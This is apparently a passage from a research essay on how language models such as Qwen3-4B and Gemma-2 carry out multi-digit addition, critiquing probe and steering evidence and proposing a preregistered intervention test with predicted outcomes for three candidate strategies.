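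The evidence from Qwen3-4B has a different weakness, because it measures what probes can read, and the model may not calculate its answer from the same information. Wen and colleagues used one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry, and calculated each digit of the answer from the two. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true column sum raised the figure to 90.5%, and substituting the true carry raised it to 96.0%. The carry is therefore the less reliable of the two, which fits the errors.

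Wen and colleagues also changed the model's answers by moving its internal state in a direction they link to a larger carry. They found this direction by comparing states where the model correctly answered 4 with states where it correctly answered 5. In the final layer, such a direction will favour 5 over 4 whether or not it relates to carrying. Borderline cases switched more easily, but we would also expect this if the model was simply less sure of its answer. A change in an earlier layer would be a better test.

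### Steps that an internal search can miss

*Modular Arithmetic* found neurons in Gemma-2-9B that respond to the hundreds and the tens when the model writes the hundreds digit of a sum, but found none that respond to the units. This seems to support the idea that the model looks only one column ahead, but its accuracy on column sums of 9 was too high for a model that ignores the units.

The likely explanation is the choice of problems. The researchers searched for neurons using only sums without carries, so a neuron that signals a carry from the units would have been in the same state throughout, and they would have missed it however important it was for other sums. The search should include problems where the model's behaviour suggests that the step matters.

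### A joint procedure

These cases suggest that researchers should predict a step from behaviour, commit to the prediction, intervene on that step and then test new problems. Gemma-2-2B is a good candidate because its accuracy on column sums of 9 was close to what the rounding rule of Wen and colleagues predicts, though that match may be luck.

Under the rounding rule, the size of the units sum should matter as well as whether it produces a carry. The experimenter can test this with 241 + 151 = 392, where the tens sum to 9 and the units to 2. The intervention replaces whatever signal the model has about the units with the signal from another sum that has the same hundreds and tens digits. The three strategies predict how often the model should then start its answer with 4 instead of 3:

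| Source of the units signal | Units sum | One-column lookahead | Column addition | Rounding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2 | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 245 + 154 = 399 | 9 | 50% | 0% | 42% |
| 245 + 155 = 400 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 249 + 159 = 408 | 18 | 50% | 100% | 95% |

The figures assume error-free column addition and the same noise as before (a standard deviation of 0.05). The experimenter should record these figures before the intervention, along with the number of problems and the result that would count against each strategy. A hundred problems of each type are enough to tell such different patterns apart.

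The experimenter can use a separate set of problems to find the signal, searching for components that affect the first digit when only the units change. Two controls make the main result easier to interpret. First, taking the signal from 242 + 150, which has the same units sum as 241 + 151, should change almost nothing. Second, replacing the states at the units digits in every layer should have the same effect as changing the digits in the problem. If the second control fails, the method is faulty, and a failure in the main test would mean little.

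The replacement will probably capture only part of the signal, so the changes may be smaller than those in the table. The pattern matters more than the exact percentages. Column addition predicts a jump between units sums of 9 and 10 and no difference between 10 and 18, while the rounding rule predicts little change from 9 to 10 and a large rise from 10 to 18. If the model looks only one column ahead, this signal may not exist, and the second control should leave the first digit unchanged.

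The last step is to test the chosen strategy on a kind of problem not used in the search, such as sums of three numbers. In 131 + 122 + 232 = 485, 136 + 127 + 237 = 500 and 139 + 129 + 239 = 507, the tens digits always sum to 8, but the units sum to 5, 20 and 27. Looking one column ahead isn't enough to determine the first digit in any of the three. If the noise stays the same, the rounding rule predicts errors on almost none of the first type, half of the second and about 8% of the third. If these predictions fail, even a successful intervention is evidence only of how the model adds two numbers.
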